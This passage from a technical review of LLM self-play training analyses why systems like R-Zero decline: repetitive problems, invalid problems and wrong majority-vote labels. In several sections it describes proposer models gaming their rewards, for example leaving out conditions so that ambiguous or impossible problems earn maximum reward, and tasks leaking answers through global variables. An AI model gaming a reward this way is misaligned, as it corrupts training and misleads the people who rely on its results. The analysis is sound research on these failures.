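| Mishra | Share of problems in the ten fullest of 128 topic clusters | An embedding model | 61.2% for the base model, 79.5% after R-Zero |

Li, He and colleagues had a coding model write a short Python program to solve each problem. They then converted the program into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each new problem, they retrieved the three closest problems from earlier rounds and asked GPT-4o whether the new one duplicated any of them. Over the same rounds, R-Zero's repetition penalty kept falling, so by the loop's own training signal the problems were becoming more varied.

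The 71% figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o had instructions to treat two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The rise to 84% is more informative, although a growing store of old problems makes a match more likely each round even if the proposer does not change. Still, the share can fall even as the store grows, as it did from 59% to 53% in the system that Li, He and colleagues built to discourage such repeats.

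Li, Huang and colleagues used a narrower rule, under which two problems belonged in the same group only if they shared a distinctive set-up and asked for the same kind of thing. A common topic or technique was not enough. For each of the first five rounds, they drew 200 problems at random from the solver's training set. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the problems one at a time and either added each to an existing group or started a new one. It was given only the text of the problems, not the round or the method that produced them. Because the order could affect the groups, the researchers repeated the procedure with three random orders and averaged the results. The rise from 17% to 69% is the best evidence that the range of exercises shrinks within a round.

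They also applied R-Zero's own BLEU clustering to a sample of 200 problems from round five. The three largest task types made up 119 of the problems (59.5%), so the largest type had at least 40. The clustering split that type into 22 clusters by wording. In a batch with the same make-up, a penalty based on task type would have been at least 0.2 for these problems, while R-Zero's wording-based penalty would have been less than 0.03 if the 22 clusters were equal in size.

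Mishra sorted problems by topic instead. He embedded about 12,500 human-written competition problems and divided them into 128 clusters, then assigned generated problems to the nearest cluster. The base model's problems fell into 89 clusters, while those of the proposer trained by R-Zero fell into 65. The trained proposer's problems were also spread less evenly, with an entropy equivalent to about 13 equally used clusters, compared with about 31 for the base model. The base model already put 61.2% of its problems in ten clusters, so training strengthened its existing tendency to concentrate on a few topics.

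One cluster held 951 of the R-Zero problems, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest n such that the polynomial xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by another polynomial. Multiplying the first polynomial by x − 1 gives xⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and the answer follows from the roots of the other polynomial. If that polynomial is x³ + x² + x + 1, the answer is 3, and if it is x⁴ + 1, the answer is 7.

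Varied wording can't be the whole explanation here, because the printed examples are worded almost identically. The penalty's limited size may matter more. The cluster held over a third of the problems. In a batch with the same proportions, a problem from the cluster that split the solver's answers evenly would still earn 0.6 after a penalty of about 0.4, while a new type of problem on which eight of the solver's ten answers agreed would earn at most 0.4.

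Mishra acknowledges that his experiments use the same clusters to define coverage and to measure it, which could make his own method look better than it is. That concern applies less to the R-Zero figures, because R-Zero never trained on those clusters. The clusters are much broader than the task types of Li, Huang and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

### When the proposer stops changing

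*Vocabulary Dropout* reports that most of the narrowing in problem variety happened between rounds one and two, before any fall in R-Zero's scores. Its experiments ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds with 4B and 8B models and measured the problems in several ways. The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different kinds of problem a set contains, stopped changing after round two, as did a measure of how much learnable structure the problems held.

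The measure of shared wording and the novelty rate, which is the share of problems whose embedding lies far from that of every earlier problem, both stayed flat throughout. Anyone monitoring only those two measures would have seen nothing wrong. The flat novelty rate is hard to reconcile with the rising duplication that Li, He and colleagues report. The results may differ because one analysis embedded the text of the problems and the other embedded programs for solving them. The novelty rate may also have been flat because the proposer was recycling old material at a steady pace from early on.

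Over the same single round, the solver's average agreement on new problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. Both final averages are above 0.7, the upper limit of the band from which the solver's training problems came. This may have happened, even though the proposer's reward peaks at 0.5, because any problem outside the band earned 0 for difficulty. By the last round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's problems fell inside the band, and at that rate about 77% of groups of four contain no problem that earns anything for difficulty. GRPO then has very little to learn from, so a proposer that has settled on problems outside the band could keep producing them.

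### What entropy measures

Low entropy in the proposer is weak evidence that its problems test the same skill. Li, He and colleagues measure entropy per token, averaged over a whole text, as does *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. Suppose that a proposer chooses among ten equally likely task types and then writes a problem 60 tokens long. The choice of type adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the entropy of the whole problem, which is only 0.04 per token. The proposer could therefore drop nine of its ten types and barely change the average. Entropy can also be high because the proposer varies the phrasing and numbers within one type.

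The Absolute Zero experiments offer limited evidence about variety because the analysis measured entropy in the model's choice of tokens and did not count types of task. Entropy was higher with a frozen proposer, which fits the idea that training the proposer narrows its output. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* also tried a proposer reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate, like R-Zero's. Entropy hardly changed, and final validation accuracy was 2% lower.

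Entropy can also change with little effect on accuracy. In a separate test, *Vocabulary Dropout* trained a 4B model on GSM8K problems with known answers, without a proposer. The model's entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 steps. Blocking a random 5% of its vocabulary in each batch left the final entropy 3.8 times higher but barely changed accuracy. Two other methods, designed to slow the loss of entropy, changed the length and make-up of an R-Zero proposer's problems by no more than 2%.

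### Does narrowing cause the decline?

The proposer's range of problems shrinks by round two. R-Zero's score levels off at about the same time, then falls after round three. This timing is consistent with the narrower range contributing to the plateau and decline. But other things also get worse over those rounds, including the share of problems that make sense, so timing alone can't establish the cause.

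*Vocabulary Dropout* tested the problems more directly, outside the loop that produced them. It took the round-five problems from two 8B runs. One run used the ordinary proposer, and the other blocked a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, which made its problems more varied. GPT-5-mini solved every problem again, and only those with matching answers were kept. A fresh 4B model was then trained on each set. Its average score was 30.1 before training, 38.2 after training on the ordinary problems, and 41.3 after training on the varied ones.

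Variety therefore added about three points. Two of the seven benchmarks, AMC and Minerva, account for about four fifths of that difference, and the comparison has no error bars. Perhaps more importantly, the narrow set, a small range of problems with reliable answers, still improved the fresh model by eight points. It could help less, or do some harm, if the solver had already practised the same exercises for four rounds, but this test did not examine that case.

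More variety does not always help. In the full loop, blocking a quarter of the vocabulary in the same way made the 4B proposer's problems more varied, but the solver averaged 36.5, compared with 38.3 without it. When Li, Huang and colleagues rejected repeated task types more strictly, the share of the five largest types in round four fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the solver scored lower in every round. They suggest that the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver still needed to practice.

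Mishra's experiments provide only weak evidence on this point. Adding a reward for rarely used topics, with nothing else changed, raised the score on a 500-problem set from MATH by 0.86 points, or about four problems. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as his own re-implementation, but its scores match the published R-Zero scores to the second decimal place on five of the seven benchmarks, including this one. He may have copied the published scores, in which case any differences between the two set-ups could also have affected the size of the gain.

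The ten-round experiment by Li, Huang and colleagues comes closest to separating the causes. Their system rejects repeated task types and invalid problems, and they reran it with each check removed in turn. Without the check for repetition, the score declined mildly and stayed above the base model's. Without the check for invalid problems, the run collapsed late, even though the system still rejected repeated types. Repetition can probably account for a plateau and some of the decline, but it did not cause a collapse by itself in these runs.

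## Problems that are trivial, unsolvable or badly posed

R-Zero's scores fell further than repetition alone seems to explain. Unlike R-Quest, R-Zero has no check for invalid problems, and its proposer can earn the maximum reward for a question that has no answer.

### Four kinds of problem

For a given solver, a problem can be:

- trivial, if the solver gets it right every time;
- hard but solvable, if the solver gets it right some of the time;
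- beyond the solver, if it has a definite answer that the solver practically never finds;
- badly posed, if it has no definite answer because its conditions are incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous.

Training can make a hard problem trivial or a previously unsolvable one solvable, but it can't give a badly posed problem an answer. In self-play, the solver's answers may not show whether a problem is badly posed or just hard, because the solver gives inconsistent answers to both.

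Li, Huang and colleagues examined 2,240 problems from R-Zero's solver training sets, drawn in nearly equal numbers from the first five rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to solve each problem and accepted it as valid only if it was self-contained and solvable and had an answer that could be marked right or wrong. It rejected 1,317 of them, or 59%. Of the rejected problems, 28.9% contained contradictions, as would a question about the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8, which can't exist. Another 27.5% had no solution, like a request for the smallest whole number whose square ends in 7. A further 23.9% were ambiguous, 13.7% lacked information, and most of the rest were poorly formed. The model was also told to reject any problem it could not assess reliably, so a few of the rejected problems may be sound but too hard for it.

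The proposer rewards in Language Self-Play, R-Zero and Absolute Zero treat the four kinds differently:

| Kind of problem | Language Self-Play, before its bonus | R-Zero, before the repetition penalty | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | higher as the solver does worse | up to 1 | up to 0.875 |
| Beyond the solver | among the highest | 0.2 if all ten answers differ, up to 1 if half share the same mistake | 0 |
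| Badly posed | among the highest | up to 1 if the answers split evenly | −1 if the code fails its checks, up to 0.875 for a vague task that passes |

### Rewarding the solver's failures

The simplest way to get hard problems is to reward the proposer when the solver does badly. Language Self-Play (Kuba et al.) does this by raising the proposer's reward when the preference model gives the solver's responses low scores. The proposer can then earn at least as much from an impossible request as from a demanding one, since no response to an impossible request can be good.

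Kuba and colleagues use three safeguards. The proposer's prompt forbids requests for things that a language model cannot do. A KL penalty keeps the proposer close to the original model, so that it doesn't write meaningless strings just to get low scores. The third safeguard is a quality bonus based on the original model's rating of each exchange from 0 to 7. Two points are for the request, one if the task is identifiable and one if the instruction is clear, specific and well structured. The other five are for the response.

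None of the seven points depends on whether the request is possible. A clearly worded impossible request can earn both of its points, and a fluent response to it can earn several more for style and clarity. Three sample requests in the paper suggest what this might lead to. The proposer's request after 500 training iterations was an ordinary question about Montessori classrooms. The request after 1,000 was to "follow these steps" to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, but it included no steps. The request after 1,500 was for a new programming language, with a working compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's response described the submarine as "highly challenging, if not impossible" but offered a design anyway, and it gave the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at the surface, when it is about 11 times.

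Three examples are weak evidence of a trend, but the scores also suggest that rewarding failure eventually stops helping. Kuba and colleagues measured how often each model's responses beat those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model they started from, which would win a third of the time against itself. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.1% without the quality bonus and 40.6% with it. They then applied self-play to a model that had already reached 40.9% by training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. Its win rate fell to 40.0% without the bonus and rose to 43.1% with it. The drop is small and the paper gives no error bars, but the three-point gap between the two versions is more substantial.

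The bonus also has to restrain the solver. With an earlier preference model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was useful.

### Rewarding an even split

R-Zero rewards the proposer most when half of the solver's answers match its majority answer. To justify this target, Huang and colleagues use p(1 − p)/2β² as a lower bound on the KL divergence between the current solver and an ideal one, where p is the solver's chance of success. The bound is largest when p is one half. They use the share of answers that match the majority as a stand-in for p.

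The bound draws on *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the result to select prompts of intermediate difficulty. The mathematics is less favourable to one half than it appears. In the usual definition, the ideal solver is the current solver with the probability of every right answer multiplied by e^(1/β), and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. The distance between the two solvers is exactly

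ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

With β = 1 and p = 1/2, the distance is 0.120, while p(1 − p)/2β² is 0.125. The expression is therefore not a true lower bound at p = 1/2, where the argument needs it, although it is a good approximation when β is large. When β is small, the distance peaks at harder problems. With β = 0.1, it is 6.7 for problems that the solver gets right 10% of the time and only 4.3 for problems it gets right half the time. The theory supports a preference for problems that the solver sometimes gets right, but not specifically for those it gets right half the time.

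The exact distance is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* describes the solver as "already optimal" in both cases. At p = 0, "already optimal" means only that the solver never produces a right answer for the reward to reinforce. So in the theory, a problem the solver never gets right has as little training value as a trivial one.

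Badly posed problems get in because agreement is not the same as success. Suppose the proposer writes this problem:

*A box holds three red balls and two blue ones. Anna draws a ball, then draws another. What is the probability that both are red?*

The problem doesn't specify whether Anna keeps the first ball. If she keeps it, the answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. If she puts it back, the answer is 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. Suppose that five of the solver's ten answers are 3/10, four are 9/25 and one is an arithmetic slip. Agreement is 0.5, so the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1, even though the solver made only one mistake.

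If the proposer had added "without putting the first one back", the solver might have answered 3/10 nine times out of ten. The proposer would then have earned 0.2, and the filter would have discarded the problem as too easy. Leaving out those six words makes the reward five times as large and gets the problem into the training set. Training then rewards the solver for answering 3/10 but not 9/25, so the solver learns to make an assumption that the problem never stated. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that this habit could also hurt the model outside mathematics, for example in programming, where code has to satisfy the conditions in the task.

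If the solver always noticed that a problem was contradictory, such as one about an impossible triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8, its ten answers would all agree and the proposer would earn nothing. The proposer gains from flaws that the solver notices only sometimes, or misses while giving several different answers. R-Zero's solver misses most flaws. Li, Huang and colleagues tested the solver from each of ten rounds on 297 problems, 176 of them invalid, and told it to reject any that were flawed. In every round, it rejected between 10% and 26% of the invalid ones.

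Replacing the vote with a fixed answer would not close this loophole. In *WIST* (2026), a model writes questions and answers from web documents and tries to answer the questions without seeing the documents. The proposer's reward again peaks when half of the attempts are correct, so the same split would still earn the maximum if the written answer to Anna's problem were 3/10. *WIST* therefore penalizes question–answer pairs that fail a validity check. *RISE* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, likewise adds a validity judgement to the proposer's reward. *RISE* warns that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty may write "pseudo-difficult but meaningless questions", such as ones that nobody could answer from the image.

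### Rewarding rare success

Absolute Zero's reward, 1 minus the solve rate with nothing for eight failures, is largest for a task that the solver gets right exactly once, but a proposer can't control the solver's luck that closely. If the solver has a chance s of solving a task on each attempt, the average reward is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸

The proposer's reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver's success rate s is about 0.26. It drops to 0.50 for a task that the solver gets right half the time, to 0.07 for one it gets right 1% of the time, and to zero for one it cannot solve. The proposer therefore earns little from tasks at the very edge of the solver's ability.

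Checking that a Python program runs without error and gives the same output twice rules out most badly posed tasks, because a program that passes almost always has a definite output. Induction tasks, in which the solver has to write a program from examples, are more easily badly posed. As Zhao and colleagues point out, infinitely many programs fit any set of input–output pairs, so the proposer adds a message to narrow them down, but the system puts no constraints on that message. If it is vague and the solver guesses the intended program twice in eight attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. The paper does not report this happening, but none of its checks would prevent it.

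Trivial tasks can pass the checks too. Zhao and colleagues tried asking the proposer to build about half of its new programs out of one to three earlier ones, hoping that the tasks would become steadily harder. The model often wrote a program that just returned the result of the old one. Such a program is valid because it runs, gives a stable output and uses the earlier program, but it is no harder. The change made no significant difference to performance and was left out of the final system. They suggest that a future version could run both programs and penalize the proposer when the results match.

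Trivial tasks do some harm in Absolute Zero, even though they earn the proposer nothing. They still enter the store, and Absolute Zero compares each answer with the average for its role and type of task, not with other answers to the same task. A right answer to a trivial task therefore beats the average, and training reinforces it.

Two other experiments show that easy tasks can be hard to tell from compromised ones. Some of the proposer's programs contained global variables that revealed the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed these variables, performance on the self-play tasks dropped, so they kept them. They suggest that the solver may still learn by reasoning towards an answer it can see. Removing comments from the programs also lowered performance significantly, and they suspect that the comments had served as hints that made otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

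In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward seems to matter less than the past examples in its prompt. Training the proposer as well as the solver raised the average score by only 1.4 points. Most of this gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 36.0 to 38.4, while the code score rose from 54.8 to 55.2. Removing the past examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the average by 3 points, to 43.8. These results come from single runs on one 7B model. One possible reason for the reward's small effect, which *CompassPlay* raises about such rewards in general, is that a solve rate alone doesn't show which tasks improve the abilities that researchers want.

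### How many of R-Zero's problems are valid

Li, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 200 problems from everything R-Zero's proposer wrote in each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

The filter lowered the proportion of valid problems. Only 27.64% of the round-five problems it kept were valid, which implies that an invalid problem was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The percentages would fit a sample in which 123 of the 200 problems passed, 34 of them valid. In that case, 45 of the 77 rejected problems were valid, so the filter rejected more valid problems than invalid ones.

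One would expect this if many of the valid problems had become easy. The solver gives the same answer almost every time to a clear problem within its ability, so its agreement rises above the filter's upper limit. Its answers to an ambiguous problem continue to vary, so its agreement stays within the filter's limits.

Li, Huang and colleagues then tested whether invalid problems harm the solver. They built two training sets of 1,273 problems each, with 766 valid problems in common. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set, and in the second set GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, keeping the same area of mathematics and changing the difficulty as little as possible. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set with the same settings. The two models scored about the same early on and then diverged, ending at 49.91 with the repaired problems and 46.54 with the invalid ones.

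The base model scored 46.17, so training on a set that was 40% invalid barely changed its score. Repairing the invalid problems produced a gain of 3.74 points. This is the most direct evidence that badly posed problems hold a solver back, because the two sets shared all their valid problems.

But the experiment has some weaknesses. The paper does not explain where the labels for the repaired problems came from. Even if the solver votes on the labels, a clearer problem is more likely to get a correct one, so part of the gain could come from better labels. Repair may also have made some problems easier or more varied, despite the instructions. The unrepaired set did not push the model below its starting score, so the experiment explains a lost gain better than it explains the fall of more than 11 points below the base model in the ten-round run.

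### Why removing the filter still hurts

Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero did worse without the filter, even though the filter may raise the share of invalid problems. Without it, the 4B model's average on three general-reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.15 to 26.69, barely above the base model's 26.34. (They describe the drop as more than 6 points, but the scores in their table differ by 4.46.) The average in mathematics fell from 49.07 to 47.35. They conclude that the filter also serves as quality control, because it removes problems on which the solver's answers hardly agree.

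The two findings are compatible. The filter removes trivial problems, which are mostly valid, so the share of valid problems falls even though the filter adds no invalid ones. Trivial problems teach the solver very little under GRPO, and because the solver trains for only 15 steps per round, each one in a batch takes the place of a problem that might have helped.

At the other end, the filter removes problems with only one or two matching answers. Many of these are probably badly posed or have nearly arbitrary labels, so Huang and colleagues are right that the filter does some quality control. But it misses problems like Anna's, where the answers split between two sensible readings. It is better described as a difficulty filter that also removes the most confused problems.

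The filter's usefulness may also depend on the training round. Huang and colleagues normally report scores after three rounds, but the 27.64% figure comes from round five. When most of the proposer's problems are valid, selecting for disagreement mainly finds hard ones. As the proposer writes more invalid problems and the solver learns to solve more of the valid ones, disagreement increasingly indicates a flawed problem. No published experiment has removed the filter in later rounds, so it is unclear whether the filter would still help then.

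The share of valid problems does not track the fall in scores, however. It was 39.5% in round five, but Li, Huang and colleagues put it at 49.0% by the end of the ten-round run, when the solver's score had dropped to 34.60, below the base model's. With samples of 200, some of that apparent recovery could be chance. By then, the majority vote was also choosing the wrong answer to nearly all of the valid problems.

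## Wrong answers used as training labels

A well-posed problem can still harm the solver if the loop labels it with the wrong answer. R-Zero uses the solver's own majority vote as the label, so a mistake that wins one vote becomes more common and more likely to win the next.

### How a mistake becomes a habit

Suppose the proposer asks how many flips of a fair coin it takes, on average, to get two heads in a row. The answer is 6, but 4 is a tempting wrong answer because two flips both come up heads one time in four. Suppose the solver answers 4 on half of its attempts, 6 on 40%, and something else on 10%.

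In a typical vote among ten answers, 4 appears five times, 6 appears four times and some other number appears once, so the label becomes 4. Agreement is 0.5, so the proposer gets the maximum reward and the problem passes the filter.

The solver then writes five new answers for training, perhaps two 4s, two 6s and a 9. The 4s get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the GRPO update makes 4 more probable and penalizes each 6, the correct answer, as much as the 9.

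How far the probabilities move depends on the training settings. Suppose one round doubles the weight of 4 relative to every other answer. Its share rises from 50% to 67%, while the share of 6 falls from 40% to 27%. After another such round, the shares are 80% and 16%.

The vote also becomes more lopsided. At the original shares, a vote of ten picks 4 outright about 56% of the time and 6 about 30% of the time, and the rest are ties. After one doubling, 4 wins about 88% of votes and 6 only about 6%. *Learning What to Practice* warns that in the early stage, when the two leading answers have similar shares, the label can change from one sample of answers to the next, and training on it can reinforce errors. Sampling more answers wouldn't help in this example, because a larger sample only identifies the most common answer more reliably. With a hundred answers instead of ten, the original shares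 would produce the wrong label about 84% of the time.

Once agreement reaches 80%, the problem drops out of training because the filter rejects it as too easy and the proposer's reward for it has fallen to 0.4. The loop's measurements don't distinguish a problem the solver has learned to get wrong from one it has mastered, so nothing in later rounds will correct the mistake. The proposer may never generate this exact problem again, but it does return to the same few task types, and an error learned on one problem would probably carry over to others of the same type.

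*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle, which it calls "false-popular mode collapse", in a simpler setting. A model answers unlabelled exam questions several times and trains on its own majority answers. The share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply with benchmark difficulty.

### Why difficulty and reliable labels conflict

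A solver is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives in 70% of its attempts are right 70% of the time. If R-Zero's solver were well calibrated, a label with nine matching votes out of ten would be right 90% of the time and would earn the proposer a reward of 0.2. With seven matching votes, the label would be right 70% of the time and the reward would be 0.6. With five, the label would be right 50% of the time and the reward would be 1.

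When the agreement rate p is at least one half, R-Zero's reward of 1 − 2|p − 1/2| simplifies to 2(1 − p). For a well-calibrated solver, this is twice the chance that the label is wrong. Below one half the reward falls again, so it doesn't favor problems with the least reliable labels. But the filter accepts problems with as few as three matching answers, and labels with that little agreement would be right only 30% of the time.

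This conflict comes from labeling answers by vote, not from preferring hard problems. In Absolute Zero, the answers come from running Python, so the label for a task the solver gets right once in eight attempts is as reliable as the label for a task it always gets right.

Training on votes can still improve a well-calibrated solver. If its answers to each of many problems split 50%, 40% and 10%, it would be right 42% of the time (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²). If it always gave its most common answer, it would be right 50% of the time. Training can therefore add up to eight points on such problems, but only once. Afterwards the solver gives the same answer almost every time but is still right only half the time, so it is no longer well calibrated and its votes carry less information. Wrong labels could therefore produce an early rise and then a plateau, even if every problem were valid.

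Real votes can be more reliable than this, depending on how the other answers are spread. When five of ten answers agree, the leading answer is probably right if the other five are all different, but the label is close to a toss-up if four of them agree on something else. R-Zero's reward and filter treat these two cases the same because they depend only on the leading answer's share.

### How often the labels are right

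Huang and colleagues checked the labels for their 4B model twice. For the main text, they sampled 200 filtered problems from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. For an appendix, they used Gemini on apparently 500 problems per round, but don't specify whether these had passed the filter. They also measured the version with one model in both roles.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a separate series of measurements in *AERO*, where one 7B model plays every role in the loop. AERO labels problems in its own way, but they also measured how accurate a majority vote would have been, using DeepSeek-R1's answers as the reference.

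| Labels | Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero 4B, main text | GPT-4o | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | | |
| R-Zero 4B, appendix | Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | |
| R-Zero 4B, one model in both roles | probably Gemini | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% | |
| AERO 7B, majority vote | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |

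The direction is clear, but the level depends on the judge. For the same model size and rounds, GPT-4o's figures are 8 to 14 points higher than Gemini's. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 13 or 14 points. Judge errors may explain some of it. A judge that makes the same mistake as the solver marks a wrong label as right, and a judge that fails on a hard problem the solver got right marks a right label as wrong. Huang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o was always right.

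The 79% in round one is also higher than a well-calibrated solver could reach, since every filtered problem has agreement of at most 70%. Either the solver's wrong answers were scattered enough to make the early votes unusually reliable, or GPT-4o shared some of the solver's mistakes. A well-calibrated solver could reach the 63% in round three.

Label accuracy can fall without the solver getting any worse. Huang and colleagues tested the solver from the end of round one on problems from different rounds. It agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the round-one problems but only 47% of the round-three problems, so the later problems were harder, or at least more confusing. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labeled a fixed pool of problems over several rounds of self-training. Label accuracy rose across the whole pool but fell among the problems selected for training, because later rounds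 selected harder ones. A drop in R-Zero's label accuracy therefore reflects both the proposer's search for harder problems and any change in the solver.

The lowest figure comes from the ten-round rerun of R-Zero by Li, Huang and colleagues. For each problem in their unfiltered samples that GPT-5.6 Sol judged valid, they compared the majority answer with a reference answer that GPT-5.6 Sol had derived independently. R-Zero and their own system, R-Quest, began with similar accuracy. By round ten, R-Quest's majority answers were right 54.69% of the time and R-Zero's 2.06%.

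The 2.06% is consistent with two right answers out of 97. The scoring gave no credit for a missing answer, so part of the failure could be that the solver stopped producing usable answers. But the same solver still scored 34.60 on the benchmarks, so it could answer a good many questions written by people. Repetition is a more likely explanation. If most of the 97 problems belonged to a few task types and the solver had a fixed wrong method for each type, those few methods would be enough to make almost every label wrong. Li, Huang and colleagues do not report which types the problems belonged to.

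The GPT-4o series estimates the share of R-Zero's training labels that were correct, while the 2.06% estimates the vote's accuracy on valid problems, including easy ones that the filter would discard. Because the filter removes problems with high agreement, one would expect accuracy to be higher on the unfiltered sample, which makes its near-zero result more surprising.

### One model in both roles

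When one model both wrote and solved the problems, its labels were less accurate than those of the two-model version in every round. The gap was 7.6 points in round one and 16.2 points in round three.

Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, which is a plausible cause but has to account for the gap in round one. Both versions start from the same base model, so at that point a separate proposer has nearly the same blind spots as the solver. However, the proposer trains for five steps before the first vote. Those steps leave the solver unchanged in the two-model version, but in the one-model version they change the weights that then produce the votes, assuming it follows the same order of training. Learning to write problems that split its answers may therefore have made the single model worse at answering them, whatever its confidence.

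The AERO results suggest that sharing a model does not always lower label accuracy by this much. In round four, 43.3% of AERO's majority votes were right, compared with 42.2% for the two-model version of R-Zero and 33.8% for the one-model version. The comparison is loose because AERO uses a different base model, judge and mix of subjects. Gao and colleagues did not run a two-model version of AERO.

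Using separate models to propose and solve questions slows the loss of label accuracy but doesn't stop it. R-Zero, which uses two models, still rewards the proposer for questions that split the solver's answers evenly, and the solver still grades its own answers.

### Labels for problems that have no answer

A wrong label can be corrected only if the problem has a right answer. The vote missed the right answer to the coin problem, 6, but a stronger model or a short simulation would find it, and the solver would then benefit from the same problem. If a problem's conditions contradict each other, no judge can supply a correct label, so the only useful response is to reject or rewrite the problem.

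Training on the wrong answer to the coin problem suppresses correct reasoning that the solver already produces 40% of the time. A problem with no answer has no correct solution to suppress, and training on it instead reinforces an unstated assumption, as with Anna's two draws from the box.

The published accuracy figures for R-Zero include both well-posed and badly posed problems. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a badly posed problem, they counted the solver's voted label as correct if it matched GPT-4o's answer and wrong if it didn't, although neither result means much. Only 27.64% of the filtered problems in round five were valid, so at most that share of their labels could be right. Yet Gemini's answers matched 42.2% of labels in round four. The rounds and samples differ, but Gemini probably matched the label on some problems that had no definite answer.

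Better voting can correct only some of the bad labels. In the later rounds, most of them may come from problems that should not have been labeled at all.

### Is label error the main cause of the decline?

Huang and colleagues describe falling label accuracy as a potential bottleneck in their main text, but conclude in an appendix that it is not the primary cause of the decline, because they found no single level of accuracy at which every model starts to get worse. They write that the 0.6B model began to decline when its labels were still 70.6% accurate, while the 4B model tolerated labels that were only 48.8% accurate. Chengsong Huang, the first author, told VentureBeat that producing good, new and progressively harder questions was a bigger challenge than producing answers.

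The comparison seems to pair each model's decline with the wrong round. The 0.6B model scored highest at the end of round one, so the 70.6% figure describes the labels from the round in which it improved. Its score fell in round two, and the 4B model's fell in round four. If each figure refers to the labels used in that round, the labels were 53.4% accurate when the 0.6B model declined and 42.2% accurate when the 4B model did. The gap in label accuracy is then 11 points, not 22.

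The remaining gap doesn't rule out label error as a cause. Models of different sizes may tolerate different amounts of error, just as they may tolerate different amounts of repetition. The 0.6B and 4B figures also come from a single run of each model, with label accuracy measured once per round.

A better argument for Huang and colleagues' view is that label accuracy hardly varied with model size. In any given round, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models were within 3.4 points of one another, so label accuracy can't explain why the 0.6B model peaked two rounds before the 4B model. Accuracy may be similar across sizes because each proposer is rewarded for problems that split its own solver's votes, whatever the solver's ability.

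Label accuracy tracks the scores much better when model size stays the same. The table below combines the published results for the one-model and two-model versions of 4B R-Zero, ordered by label accuracy.

| Label accuracy | Version and round | Change in held-out score during the round |
|---|---|---|
| 71.0% | two models, round 1 | +5.49 |
| 63.4% | one model, round 1 | +4.74 |
| 56.2% | two models, round 2 | +0.38 |
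| 48.8% | two models, round 3 | +0.68 |
| 46.6% | one model, round 2 | −0.36 |
| 42.2% | two models, round 4 | −2.60 |
| 33.8% | one model, round 4 | −1.68 |
| 32.6% | one model, round 3 | −1.38 |

The score rose in every round with labels above 48% accuracy and fell in every round with labels below 47%. This suggests a threshold, but eight rounds from two runs are too few to establish one. Changes of less than a point are within the noise, and the gains in round one may partly reflect the model learning to present its answers properly. Repetition and invalid problems also increased over the rounds. Comparing the two versions within the same round partly controls for these factors. The version with more accurate labels did better in rounds one to three but lost more in round four, perhaps because its score was higher before that round.

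The solver can learn from the voted labels only if they are right more often than its own answers. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the base model was right on 48% of round-one problems and the labels on 79%. On round-two problems, the solver that had presumably voted on them was right on 53% and the labels on 69%. In round three, the figures were 45% and 63%. The labels' advantage was therefore 31 points in round one, 16 in round two and 18 in round three. After each round of training, the solver's accuracy on that round's problems changed by +11, −1.5 and +5.5 points. With only 200 problems per round, the last two changes could be chance, but they are consistent with the solver having learned most of what it could from the votes in the first round. The labels were still more accurate than the solver's own answers in round three, which counts against the idea that they had become harmful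 by then.

#### Training with deliberately wrong labels

The cleanest test of wrong labels comes from outside self-play. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of mathematics problems and varied only the labels. The wrong labels were mistakes the model itself had made on those problems, much like the wrong majority answers in R-Zero.

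Earlier work had suggested that training could succeed even when every label was wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data set behind that claim and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" labels were right. Removing these left 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. Training on this set gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than training on correct labels. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the expected format. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

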